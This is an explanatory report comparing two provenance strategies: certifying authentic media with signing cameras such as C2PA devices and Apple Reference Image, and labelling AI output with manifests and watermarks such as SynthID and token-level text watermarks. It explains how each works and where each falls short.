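# Certifying the Authentic or Labelling the Synthetic: Two Strategies for AI Accountability

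## Two ways to say where content came from

Provenance is the record of where a photograph, recording or text came from, what made it and what anyone has done to it since. Image and sound generators now produce material that people struggle to tell from real photographs and recordings, so companies, newsrooms and lawmakers want to show viewers that record. One strategy is *certifying the authentic*, which means giving genuine items (or real people) a proof that others cannot easily obtain. The other is *labelling the synthetic*, which means marking what machines produce or do. Both strategies began with media, but the same choice now arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on websites and other software with little step-by-step direction.

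Suppose a river floods a town. A newspaper photographer takes a picture of the main street under water, and someone at home uses an image generator to make an equally convincing picture of the same street. One strategy is to certify the authentic picture. The photographer's camera attaches a signed record of which device took the photograph and when, and the newspaper can add its own signature on publication. The generated picture has no such record, and the person at home cannot make one because the secret needed to produce it is inside the camera. The other strategy is to label the synthetic picture. The generator hides a signal in the picture's pixels or attaches a note that AI made it, and the photograph is left unmarked.

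A society can both certify authentic pictures and label synthetic ones. If it does only one, a viewer who sees an unmarked picture has to guess whether it belongs to the other class or should have been marked but wasn't. Certification depends on photographers and camera makers, who mostly want viewers to believe them. Whoever builds the generator has to add the labels, and labelling works only as long as the person using the generator leaves them in place.

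### The tools

A *hash* is a short string of digits that a fixed procedure computes from a file. One common procedure, SHA-256, gives 256 bits whether the file is a thumbnail or a feature film. Hashes are useful because changing a single bit of the file produces a very different hash, and because nobody can in practice construct a second, sensible-looking file with the same hash.

A *digital signature* builds on the hash. The signer holds two mathematically related keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may have. Friedman (1993), in *Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images*, a patent application from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, sets out the procedure for a camera:

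1. The camera computes the hash of the image file.
2. It encrypts that hash with its private key. The result is the signature, which the camera stores beside the image. The image itself stays readable by everyone.
3. Anyone who wants to check the image computes its hash afresh, decrypts the signature with the public key, and compares the two hashes.

If they match, the file is exactly what the camera produced, because altering even one pixel would make them differ. Many newer schemes replace the encryption in step 2 with different arithmetic, but the check still establishes that the data have not changed and that the holder of the private key signed them.

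A public key doesn't identify its owner. A forger can generate a pair of keys, sign a doctored picture and hand out the matching public key, and the check will succeed. Friedman proposed that manufacturers publish lists of their valid keys. The usual solution today is a *certificate*, a statement by a trusted authority that a given public key belongs to a given device, company or program. *AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft design for authenticating news media, proposed that an alliance of media organisations run such an authority. The alliance would verify a publisher's identity and issue it a credential, and the publisher could then issue further credentials to its own departments or staff. Secure websites already use a similar system. According to the paper, an intact signature by itself shows only that nobody has changed the file, and establishing provenance also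 requires linking the signature to an identity the viewer knows.

The most widely adopted format for such signed records comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its *manifest*, shown to viewers as Content Credentials, is a signed set of statements about how a file was made and edited. Ordinary photo metadata, such as the Exif fields that cameras write, can hold similar statements, but anyone can edit it without leaving a trace. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of all these methods, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) caution that a valid manifest, like any valid signature, shows who vouches for the content but does not prove it true. Viewers still have to decide whether to trust the signer.

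A *watermark* sits in the content itself. An encoder makes changes to the pixels or sound that people hardly notice, and a matching detector can find them later, often even after the file has been compressed or cropped. The hidden signal usually carries facts about provenance, or at least an ID number that leads to them. Designers can make a watermark "robust", meant to survive ordinary editing, or "fragile", meant to break under mild changes and so reveal them. They also choose whether to give the detector only to the company's own staff, to licensed parties such as journalists and platforms, or to everybody. Anyone can read a visible label, such as a logo or caption, but it is easy to crop out or fake.

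A *fingerprint* is a compact summary of an item, which software computes without changing the item and looks up in a database of summaries stored earlier. A "hard" hash like SHA-256 matches only exact copies. A "soft" hash, computed from a coarser version of the picture, stays the same under small edits, so a resized copy still matches. Unrelated pictures sometimes match as well, and Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the matches.

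Everyday usage is looser than this. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 policy documents from the United States and the European Union, 43 of them bills or laws, and found the terminology inconsistent. In public debate, "AI watermarking" can mean hidden signals, visible labels, metadata tags and even detectors that don't look for a mark. "Fingerprint" is also used loosely, and many people apply it to any hash or signature.

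### What a mark asserts and what carries it

A mark can indicate that content is genuine or that a machine made it. Signed metadata, a signal inside the content, and a database lookup can each convey either claim, which gives six combinations. Young and colleagues note that all three methods work for camera footage, fully generated media and mixtures of the two. People tend to pair signatures with genuine photographs and watermarks with AI output, but this habit has no technical basis.

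| Carrier | Assertion: genuine | Assertion: machine-made |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | A Leica M11-P or Google Pixel 10 attaches a C2PA manifest to a photograph | An image generator attaches a C2PA manifest stating that AI made the picture |
| Signal in the content | AMP hides an ID in a publisher's video that leads back to the publisher's signed manifest | Google's SynthID hides a watermark in AI output |
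| Database lookup | The eyeWitness to Atrocities app hashes footage at capture; a server holds the footage and checks it against that hash | A generator's operator stores a soft hash of each output and checks suspect pictures against the store |

The lower right cell describes a design rather than a named product. Young and colleagues suggest that AI providers consider using fingerprints alongside manifests and watermarks where the risk of abuse is high. They doubt that fingerprints can give the public a confident answer and expect storing them to become expensive, but they think fingerprints could help investigators who examine suspect items by hand.

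AMP used all three carriers for a single assertion. The publisher signs a manifest, but the services that deliver video re-encode it for different screens and connections. This changes the bits, so a signature over the original file no longer matches. England and colleagues therefore added a watermark carrying the manifest's ID, and a database in which a browser could look up a manifest from a fragment of the video. For their own analysis, Fábrega and colleagues adopt a definition that ties watermarks to AI-generated content. That definition fits the current policy debate but would exclude AMP's watermark, which marks real news.

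The top row matters most for comparing the two strategies. Both of its cells use the same cryptography. When a generator company signs its output, the statement "our system produced this" becomes hard to forge, so nobody can easily attribute a picture to the company falsely. But the signature doesn't keep the statement attached to the picture. The photographer at the flood has good reason to keep the manifest on the file, while someone who wants to pass off a generated flood as real has good reason to delete it. A signed "made by AI" manifest is therefore still a label, and it works only if the people who handle the file leave it in place. In the rest of this report, the two strategies differ in what they assert, and each can use different carriers.

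### From the trustworthy camera to Mosseri's memo

Certification is the older idea in digital photography, and it did not originally concern AI. Friedman's *The trustworthy digital camera* (1993) responded to personal computers, which had made photographs easy to doctor. With film, an examiner could compare a print with its negative, but a digital camera leaves no physical original. Friedman proposed storing a unique private key in each camera, on a chip that nobody could read once it left the factory, and printing the public key on the camera's nameplate. If someone cracked one camera, only that camera's pictures would be discredited. The signed file would also include a coloured border recording the date, the light level and the distance at which the lens had focused. The focusing distance was meant to expose anyone who photographed a doctored print at close range and presented the result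 as an original. Friedman granted that people could still lie with an authentic photograph, through false perspective or a misleading caption.

Three years later, *An Authenticated Camera* (Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues, 1996) described protocols for proving that a particular camera took an image at a particular time and place. The camera had to communicate with a base station before and after each series of pictures, so the system was far from ready for everyday use.

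Human-rights groups took up the idea in the 2010s for a different reason. They worried less about fakes fooling people than about governments and others dismissing real footage, from Syria for instance, as fake. In late 2013 the video-advocacy organisation WITNESS and the software developers of the Guardian Project released InformaCam, an app that gathered metadata about a recording and signed it; its successor is ProofMode. Gregory (2014), of WITNESS, argued that a specialist app would not be enough. The next bystander to film police violence, as George Holliday filmed the beating of Rodney King, would not have the app installed, and in a dangerous place having it could mark someone as an activist. Gregory wanted an "eyewitness mode" in every ordinary camera.

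By the end of the decade deepfakes had brought technology companies to the same idea. WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), based on 21 interviews with people building or studying authentication tools, summarised the reasoning that if nobody can reliably detect fakes, real recordings should be authenticated at the moment of capture. WITNESS supported the tools but wanted them to be optional and only one signal of trust among several. A few weeks later, England and colleagues started from the same premise about detection, calling machine-learning methods "destined to fail" as fakes improved.

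C2PA came out of this work. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded it in February 2021, combining an Adobe-led project for creators with Project Origin, a Microsoft and BBC news effort. C2PA (2021) described its purpose as developing standards for "certifying the source and history" of media. The format can carry whatever the signer asserts, and once image generators spread, companies began to use manifests designed for certifying authentic media to label AI output also.

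Labelling gained political backing in July 2023, when seven AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House to develop provenance systems, watermarks or both for AI-generated audio and images. For the next two years, public attention stayed mostly on labelling synthetic content.

It has since moved partway back. On 31 December 2025, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, posted a 20-slide memo (text reproduced in Malik, 2026, *What Is Instagram's Adam Mosseri Really Saying in His Year End Memo*). Mosseri wrote that platforms would get worse at identifying AI content as AI improved, and that it would be "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". The next slide makes clear that by "fingerprint" he meant a signature that camera manufacturers would add to images at capture. He asked for both AI labels and verification of authentic content, although headlines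 presented the memo as a choice of one strategy over the other. He also asked for both in the longer version quoted in BetaNews' *Adam Mosseri suggests highlighting ‘real media’ rather than AI content*.

Mosseri's argument also applies to only some detectors. Growing realism defeats software that searches a picture for telltale flaws, but realism alone does not defeat a watermark, because the detector looks for a signal that the generator added on purpose, and a flawless picture can carry that signal as well as a clumsy one. The case against relying on labels has to rest on other problems, chiefly that some generators never add the mark and some users strip it. Malik, a longtime technology writer, is suspicious of the memo for another reason and reads it as Instagram's attempt to become the one who decides what counts as real. But Young and colleagues, writing the month after the memo, also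 expected attention to move from synthetic content to validating what is real. In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image, an optional iPhone mode in which the camera sensor signs what it captures. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomed it as close to what WITNESS had requested from camera makers more than a decade earlier.

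### Where accountability comes in

Accountability requires identifying the party responsible for an item or an act, and then imposing a consequence on that party. A mark can achieve at most the first step, and often only part of it.

If someone used the generated flood picture to collect donations for victims who do not exist, a watermark may show which company's generator made it. The watermark does not show who ran the appeal, or who typed the prompt unless the company kept a record and will share it. Even if those responsible are identified, they face no consequences until a platform, a regulator or a court acts. Similarly, the photograph's signature may identify a camera or a newspaper, but if the caption puts the flood in the wrong town, readers depend on the newspaper's willingness to correct it.

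Footage from the eyeWitness app contributed to the 2018 conviction of two militia commanders in the Democratic Republic of Congo for crimes against humanity, including murder and torture. The case shows how much the rest of the chain can require. The International Bar Association launched the app in 2015, after four years of research into what courts would accept as evidence. The app computes a hash when someone records a video, and the server computes another when the file arrives. If the two match, nobody changed the file in between. The system then logs everyone who opens it. In a tenth-anniversary statement, the International Bar Association (2025) counted more than 85,000 recordings and over 104 legal dossiers.

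TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities* (2019) quotes Wendy Betts, then the project's director, as saying that this kind of video "cannot stand alone in a trial". She said it needs support from testimony and documentary research. The matching hashes could show that a file was intact, but not who had commanded the men responsible for the crimes.

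## Certifying genuine capture: how a camera signs a picture

Signing cameras still follow the procedure that Friedman set out in 1993. Leica, Sony, Nikon and Google record the result in C2PA's format, while Apple built a separate system for Reference Image. The two designs differ in how early the camera signs the picture and in whom the viewer must trust. In both, anyone can point a signing camera at a computer screen and get a signed picture of whatever the screen shows.

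### A C2PA capture, step by step

Suppose the newspaper's photographer is standing in the flooded main street with a C2PA camera. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification (version 2.3 dates from December 2025), leaves it open whether hardware or software inside the camera does the work. Either way, the sequence is roughly this:

1. The camera processes the shot into a JPEG and computes a hash of the file. It skips the stretch of the file where the manifest will go, since a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself. C2PA's name for this hash is a *hard binding*, because it ties the manifest to one particular file.
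2. The camera writes the *assertions*, which are separate statements about the picture. They typically include details of the camera and a thumbnail, and the hard binding is one of them. Another is compulsory: C2PA's implementation guidance requires every standard manifest to state whether the file is new or an existing file opened for editing, and a new one needs a note of its source, such as a camera or an AI model.
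3. It lists the assertions in a short document, the *claim*, with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with its private key. The claim contains a hash of every assertion, and one assertion contains the hash of the image, so this single signature covers everything.
5. It adds its certificate chain: the camera's own certificate, then that of the authority that issued it, and sometimes that of a higher authority which vouches for the issuer.
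6. If it can, it adds a time-stamp, which is a signed statement from a time-stamping authority that the signature already existed at a given moment. The whole bundle then goes into the JPEG.

The time-stamp lets people check a signature indefinitely, even after the camera's certificate expires. The certificate behind the flood picture will probably have expired long before 2036. Without a time-stamp, someone checking the picture that year could not tell a signature made in 2026 from one that a thief had made a week earlier with an old key and a false date.

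A camera in a flooded town may be offline and unable to request a time-stamp. Google (2025) addressed this by building a time-stamping authority into the Pixel 10. A secure part of the hardware keeps a clock separate from the one the user can change in Android. The phone synchronises this clock whenever it is online, and the clock continues to run offline for as long as the phone has power.

Checking a picture does not require contacting the photographer. The checking software, or validator, finds the latest manifest in the file and tests the signature on its claim with the public key from the certificate. It then checks, in the order C2PA specifies, the time-stamp, the certificate's revocation status, the assertions against their hashes in the claim, and finally the picture against the hard binding. The validator also follows the chain of certificates up to an authority on the C2PA Trust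 List, which names the top-level authorities whose certificates are accepted. C2PA keeps a separate list for time-stamping authorities.

Different checks catch different kinds of tampering. If someone paints a rescue boat out of the flood, the picture no longer matches the hard binding. If someone changes the recorded date, that assertion no longer matches its hash. But if a forger builds a whole manifest around a generated picture of a flood and signs it with a home-made key and certificate, every hash will match. Only the check against the trust list will catch the forgery, because no authority on the list issued the certificate. Whoever chooses those authorities therefore in effect decides which cameras' signatures are trusted.

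The procedure starts with the finished JPEG in step 1. To produce that JPEG from the sensor data, a modern phone may merge several exposures, remove noise and adjust colours. If malicious software swaps in a different picture during this processing, the camera will hash and sign the wrong picture, and every later check will succeed.

### Apple Reference Image

Apple (2026) designed its Reference Image mode to address this gap. So far it works only with the main sensor of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max.

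A camera's sensor doesn't directly produce a viewable picture. Each of its light-sensitive cells usually sits behind a filter and measures only one colour, so software has to estimate the missing colours from neighbouring cells (*demosaicing*), adjust the brightness and compress the result. The camera could sign the raw values before the software changes them, but people can't view those values as a picture. If it signs the finished picture instead, the software could already have altered the image. In Apple's approach, the phone signs a raw "digital negative", and Apple's servers later "develop" it into a viewable picture.

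According to Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, each sensor generates its own key pair when it first starts up on the production line. The private key never leaves the sensor, and Apple certifies the public one. The phone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, also has a key. Rechsteiner (2026) explains in *Apple Reference Image* that a manufacturing record links the two, so Apple can check later that both parts came from the same phone.

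When the photographer switches to Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a special state. It signs the pixel values immediately after capture, and its own firmware cannot modify them. Because the data are signed before they reach the operating system, malicious software can delete the picture but cannot alter or replace it without breaking the signature. The Secure Enclave signs the few facts that come from outside the sensor, such as the zoom and the focal length.

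Apple uses signed tokens from its timestamp service, rather than the phone's clock, to establish the time of capture. The phone fetches a token every 15 minutes on average and stores the latest one in the negative. Nobody could have had that token before Apple issued it, so the picture must be more recent than the token. After the capture, the phone requests another timestamp, which sets the latest possible time of capture.

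If the last token arrived at 14:05, the photographer pressed the shutter at 14:12 and the second timestamp came at 14:13, Apple would guarantee that the picture was taken between 14:05 and 14:13. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) describes how the phone can also add the upper bound later, when it reconnects to the network. If the flood had knocked out the network until evening, the window would stretch to several hours. Rechsteiner reports that when Apple cannot verify the lower bound, it substitutes 31 March 2026, a date before the feature existed.

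The negative can stay on the phone indefinitely, next to an ordinary photo that the owner can edit. To get a reference image, the owner has to send the negative to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that not even Apple can see the data on them. According to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), a test version of the operating system lists what the phone sends: the raw image, the sensor's signatures, the time frame and the sensor's unique hardware identifiers.

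The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone. A neural network then gives the negative a confidence score for whether the data have the physical characteristics of real output from an Apple sensor. Only after these checks do the servers demosaic, tone-map and compress the picture. Apple has to be trusted not to change anything at this stage, but it invites experts to examine the software that develops the picture, in a passage reproduced in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). Apple also records every version of the software it runs on these servers in a tamper-proof public log.

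Finally, Apple's signing service signs the JPEG. All reference images carry the same Apple signature, so a viewer can tell that an iPhone took the picture but not which one. The signature combines a conventional method, RSA-3072, with a newer one, ML-DSA-87, which should resist attacks by quantum computers.

Apple can also revoke a single photo or every photo from a given sensor, for instance if an attacker gets hold of that sensor's key. To do this, it keeps a private record that links each photo's ID number to a sensor but doesn't include the image. Viewers' devices store the list of revoked photos locally, so Apple doesn't learn who is viewing a picture when they check it. Gregory adds that Apple keeps a running score for each camera and can revoke a whole series of pictures if it drifts too far from what the sensor should physically produce.

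*Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quoted this part of the design, and a reader asked what would stop someone from deliberately compromising a journalist's phone so that Apple invalidates all the evidence on it. Revoking single photos helps only if Apple can tell the forged ones from the real ones, which it may not be able to do if someone has extracted the sensor's key.

### Where the trust sits

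| | C2PA camera | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|
| What the camera signs | Usually the finished file | Raw pixel values, inside the sensor |
| Who signs the picture that viewers see | The camera, under its own certificate | Apple's signing service |
| Who decides which signers count | C2PA, through its trust list | Apple |
| Time of capture | A time-stamp, or the device's own clock | A range set by Apple's timestamp service |
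| Later edits | Editing software can add further manifests | The reference image stays fixed and the owner edits a separate copy |
| If something goes wrong | The issuing authority revokes a certificate | Apple revokes one photo or all photos from a sensor |

C2PA bases its trust model on the identity of the signer. Many companies can sign, and a viewer who trusts Leica but not an unknown phone maker can judge their pictures accordingly. But viewers depend on each maker to protect its keys and write sound firmware. With Apple, they depend on one company for the sensor, the developing, the signature and the revocation list. One sceptical reader on Schneier's blog said that Apple, rather than the photographer, now vouches for the image. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports a similar worry among developers, who pointed out that the promise of anonymity depends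 on Apple's cloud.

Apple makes four complaints about existing systems, most of which use C2PA. They attach provenance data only after capture. They can be compromised at any point in the editing chain, and the viewer has no way to notice. They get the time from the device's general operating system. They can also endanger photographers by tying a picture to a particular device or person.

The best answers to Apple's complaints about time and identity come from Google, which published its answers a year before Apple's paper. The Pixel's clock is isolated from Android, and Google manages the phone's certificates so that nobody can link one picture to another or to the person who took it. The complaints are therefore fair against some C2PA products but not against the standard itself.

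The complaint about late signing is harder to answer. Google can point out that the Pixel Camera app holds Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating that C2PA's Conformance Program currently defines, which is some evidence that the phone protects its keys and camera software well. But the app still signs the picture after software has processed it, while Apple's design prevents attackers from tampering with a substantial part of that process. Another of Schneier's readers argued that Apple could have done all this within C2PA and gained compatibility with other tools. This seems plausible, since the specification allows hardware to generate a claim, and nothing obvious prevents a sensor from signing first and a company's server from issuing the final manifest.

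C2PA has an editing chain because newspapers crop and brighten pictures and want to record those changes. Apple avoids the risk of such a chain by not certifying edits. That protects the reference image, but the newspaper has no signed record of the version it prints.

Both camps put the private key in protected hardware. Young and colleagues concluded in their Microsoft study that ordinary offline cameras cannot support high-confidence results without secure hardware, and they recommend secure enclaves. Unlike the users of a service that signs pictures on its own servers, a camera's owner has physical possession of the key, with unlimited time and privacy to open the case or load altered firmware. A manifest from a camera without such protection is still evidence, but its strength depends on how hard somebody would have tried to fake it. Even expensive cameras can fail, as in 2025, when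 a flaw in a Nikon model let users obtain valid signatures on pictures from other sources.

### What a valid signature proves

If Apple's system works as designed, a valid reference image proves that an iPhone's sensor recorded this light during this period, and that Apple's published software turned the recording into this picture. A typical C2PA camera supports the slightly weaker conclusion that a device with a recognised certificate signed exactly this file while the certificate was valid. To conclude that the device also took the picture, one must trust that its firmware worked correctly.

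Neither conclusion establishes that the caption is accurate or that the scene wasn't staged. Apple's system would not catch a caption that put the flood in the wrong town, because it doesn't use location data. Gregory considers the omission a strength because location data are often inaccurate and can expose the photographer.

The time window does rule out some false captions. People often pass off old disaster pictures as today's news, but a reference image from last spring cannot show this morning's flood. This works only if the reference image is still with the picture, and someone who recycles an old photograph has no reason to include it.

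Apple calls its main requirement "semantic authenticity" and defines it as a reference image faithfully showing what the sensor captured. Despite the name, this concerns the path from sensor to picture, not the meaning of the scene. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the company's page for its C2PA-based service, states this limit more directly in a footnote, which explains that the service verifies how a photo was created and not "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true".

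### Photographing a screen

The person at home with the generated flood can get it signed by displaying it on a large, sharp monitor, darkening the room and photographing the monitor with a signing camera. This requires no stolen key or altered firmware. The sensor did record that light at that time, and the signature will remain valid. Strictly speaking, the certificate is true, because it certifies a photograph of a monitor, but viewers will take the picture for a photograph of a street.

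Sony addresses this problem with a depth check, a modern version of Friedman's recorded focusing distance. As the photographer shoots, the camera records information that helps show whether the subject was a real, three-dimensional scene or a flat image on a screen. Sony's verification service uses this information, and the photographer can publish the result as a report with its own web address. This currently covers still images but not video.

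The depth check blocks the easiest attack, which is to photograph a fake image on a monitor, because the camera can detect that the screen is flat. It cannot detect a staged scene, because a film set has depth too. Detecting depth is still more informative than detecting a flat surface, since a photograph of a leaked letter, a painted wall or a computer screen may be honest.

Gregory noticed that Apple's paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for photographed screens. He calls recapture a common attack and notes that specialist capture apps have guarded against it for some time. The developers in InfoQ's account raised the same objection. Apple describes its confidence score as a measure of whether the data have the physical characteristics of an Apple sensor's output. A photograph of a monitor is also an Apple sensor's output, so that measure alone would not expose it. The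 network might also have learned to spot the fine grid of a display, but outsiders cannot tell because Apple keeps its workings private to avoid helping attackers.

The undeveloped negative may contain another clue. According to Apple's support guide, as quoted by a reader on Schneier's blog, an undeveloped picture may include the full frame, whatever the zoom setting. If the forger zoomed in to hide the edges of the monitor, an investigator with the negative might still see them. A careful forger would avoid this by filling the whole frame with the screen. The negative may also be gone, because the phone moves it to the deleted photos after development and erases it 30 days later unless the owner recovers it.

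### Certifying a picture without a signing camera

Most photographs have no signature and never will, because the cameras that took them couldn't sign pictures. *Calibrated authentication* is a statistical way to certify some of these photographs from the pixels alone. Apple's confidence score is also statistical, but Apple uses it to back up the cryptographic signature. Gregory distinguishes between the signature, which is either valid or invalid, and the score, which is probabilistic.

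A tester first needs some measurable quantity on which photographs and generated pictures tend to differ. One candidate is how badly an image generator does when it tries to reproduce the picture. A generator can usually rebuild something very close to its own output, but it makes more mistakes with a real street full of odd reflections and half-legible shop signs. Call the size of the mistake *s*. The tester computes *s* for a large set of pictures known to be fake, and chooses a threshold *t* that only a small share α of them exceed:

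P(*s* > *t* | the picture is fake) ≤ α

Choosing this threshold is called calibration, and α is the *false acceptance rate*, the share of fakes that the test wrongly certifies. A new picture that scores above *t* gets a certificate. A picture that scores below *t* gets no verdict rather than being declared fake, because a generator can easily reproduce many real photographs, such as those of a clear sky or a white wall.

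Even with an α of 1%, most certificates can be wrong if fakes greatly outnumber real photographs. Suppose the test certifies 30% of real photographs. Among 1,000 real and 1,000 fake pictures, it would certify 300 real ones and 10 fakes, so about 3% of its certificates would be wrong. Now suppose that after a disaster a newsroom receives 100 real pictures and 10,000 fakes. The same test would certify 30 real pictures and 100 fakes, so more than three quarters of its certificates would be wrong.

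The error rate also holds only for fakes like those in the calibration set. A new generator may reproduce real streets much better, or produce pictures that are harder to rebuild. The tester can raise the threshold in response, but then fewer real photographs pass. Mosseri's argument that detection gets worse as AI improves applies to this test, but not to a well-made signature.

Forgers can also keep trying until a fake passes. If 1% of fakes pass, someone with access to the test who generates 1,000 versions of the flood can expect about ten to be certified. Trying 1,000 random keys would not help them forge a digital signature. If a false certificate is discovered, there is no device to investigate, key to revoke or signer to question, because the certificate did not depend on any of them.

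## Labelling machine output: how watermarks and AI tags work

The person at home who generates a picture of the flood needs no camera or certificate. If the file is labelled as machine-made, the label usually comes from the company behind the generator. These companies use three kinds of label, often more than one on the same file.

One way to label machine output is with signed metadata. The generator writes a C2PA manifest much as a camera does, except that the manifest names an AI system as the source. When Anthropic's model Claude produces a PNG, JPEG or SVG file, for example, it attaches a signed note that Claude made or processed the file, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). OpenAI says that ordinary actions such as uploading, downloading, changing the format, resizing or taking a screenshot can remove or break this metadata.

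Another kind of label is a visible notice, such as the marks OpenAI has put on videos made with its Sora generator. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) cites research from 2017 as evidence that visible marks no longer work now that deep learning can remove them.

A hidden watermark can survive a screenshot, which destroys a manifest, so in May 2026 OpenAI began adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, to images that already carried C2PA manifests. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) calls such a watermark the functional opposite of a digital signature, since it should remain detectable even after significant alterations to the file. The drawback of this tolerance is that a watermark detector gives a statistical answer rather than the yes or no of a signature check.

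### SynthID-Image

SynthID-Image adds its mark after the generator has finished the picture. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder produces a nearly identical copy that contains the mark, and the decoder scores how likely any picture is to contain it.

Google DeepMind trains the two for opposite ends of the same task. In simplified form, each round of training goes like this:

1. The encoder marks a copy of a picture *x*, producing *x*′. The difference that a viewer would perceive, *d*(*x*, *x*′), has to stay below a limit ε.
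2. The training program applies a random everyday edit, such as a crop or heavier compression, to both the marked and the unmarked version.
3. The decoder scores both. It incurs a penalty if it misses the mark in one or reports a mark in the other.
4. Both networks adjust so as to reduce the penalty.

The encoder therefore learns, without anyone specifying which pixels to change, to put its signal where it survives cropping and compression, and the decoder learns to find it there.

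Setting the limit ε involves a trade-off, because a stronger signal is easier to detect and can carry more information, but people may notice it. Gowal and colleagues found automatic measures of picture quality too unreliable for judging this, so they relied on people. Team members compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one, and the team aimed for a success rate close to the 50% expected from guessing. Outside raters then saw only one version of each picture and looked for flaws. If the rate of reported flaws did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked pictures, the team concluded that the watermark was invisible. This test is reasonable, but with too few raters it could miss a real difference.

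Some generators add the watermark while making the picture, which can avoid any loss of quality. Google adds it afterwards so that one encoder can serve all its present and future models. Adding it during generation would require a separate detector for each model, and Gowal and colleagues expect platforms to run the detector far more often than the encoder, eventually on most of what people share online. Rijo (2026) adds in *Explaining SynthID* that Google keeps each version of the encoder fixed so that pictures already in circulation remain detectable, but can keep improving the decoder. Google leaves some pictures, such as flat-coloured logos, unmarked because a watermark would be visible.

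Along with the mark, the encoder can hide a *payload*, a short message that might identify the generator or the business customer using it. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, hides a 136-bit payload in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The decoder detects the mark and reads the payload separately, so it can recognise a damaged picture as watermarked even when it can no longer read the message.

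In the October 2025 paper, Google tested SynthID-O against 30 kinds of edit, which covered colour changes, noise, overlays, loss of quality, cropping and rotation, and combinations of these. Google set the detector to a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it would wrongly report a mark in one in a thousand unmarked pictures. Rijo reports that across the worst-case edits, the detector found 99.72% of the marked pictures and the next best method found 83.37%. On the hardest test, which combined edits at full strength, SynthID-O found 98.06% and its strongest rival found 55.96%.

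Google ran these tests itself and chose the edits, which simulate what ordinarily happens to a picture as it passes through phones and websites. It is harder to protect the mark from someone who deliberately tries to remove it, and Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible. Even a 0.1% false-positive rate is high for a detector that scans the web, because it would wrongly flag a million out of every billion unmarked pictures.

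### Counting green words

An encoder can change a picture's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, but a reader can see every character of a text. Text watermarks are therefore added earlier, while the model is generating the text.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. In Anthropic's example, either "overcast" or "grey" could follow "The weather today was cold and", and readers will hardly care which is drawn. A watermark makes use of thousands of choices like this one.

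*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to watermark text. The big AI companies now use other schemes, but the counting is easiest to follow in this one. Before each token, the program feeds a secret key and the preceding text into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. It uses this output to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then slightly raises the probability of the green tokens before drawing the next token. The lists change at every step, so no particular word becomes suspiciously common.

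The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the lists for each position in the text and counts how many tokens are green. A human writer knows nothing of the lists and will hit green tokens only at the rate expected by chance. If γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, *T* the number of tokens and *g* the number of green ones, the test is:

z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

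The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. In a 200-token passage with half the vocabulary green at each step, chance would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, the surplus of 30 gives z ≈ 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score that high if the tokens behave like independent coin flips.

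A provider that accepts a false positive rate of 1% sets the threshold at z = 2.33, which means 117 green tokens out of 200. The threshold is harder to reach in a short text. In a passage of 40 tokens, the same 65% share of green tokens (26 of them) gives only z ≈ 1.9. The surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the text's length, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of the length, so a text four times as long with the same share of green tokens has twice the score.

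The green list's drawback is that favouring green tokens changes what the model writes. Most schemes now in use are *distortion-free*, meaning that each token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it when averaged over all possible keys. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the earliest such scheme, known as Gumbel-max, in 2022 while working at OpenAI. For each candidate token, the key and the preceding words produce a number *R* between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token with the largest *R*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the model's probability for it. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an *R* of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and an *R* of 0.8. The results are about 0.32 and 0.57, so the program picks "grey", although averaged over all keys it would pick "overcast" exactly 60% of the time. The chosen tokens tend to have high values of *R*, so the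 detector adds up a score that is higher for such tokens.

SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, belongs to a family of methods that began with Aaronson's proposal, but it chooses each token through a tournament. The model draws several candidate tokens, and keyed functions pick the winners of successive rounds until one token remains. Google tested this on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in how often users gave watermarked and unwatermarked responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

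### Why code and mathematics carry a weak signal

A watermark can only use choices that the model would otherwise leave to chance. Anthropic points out, for example, that the next word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has to be "Mathematica".

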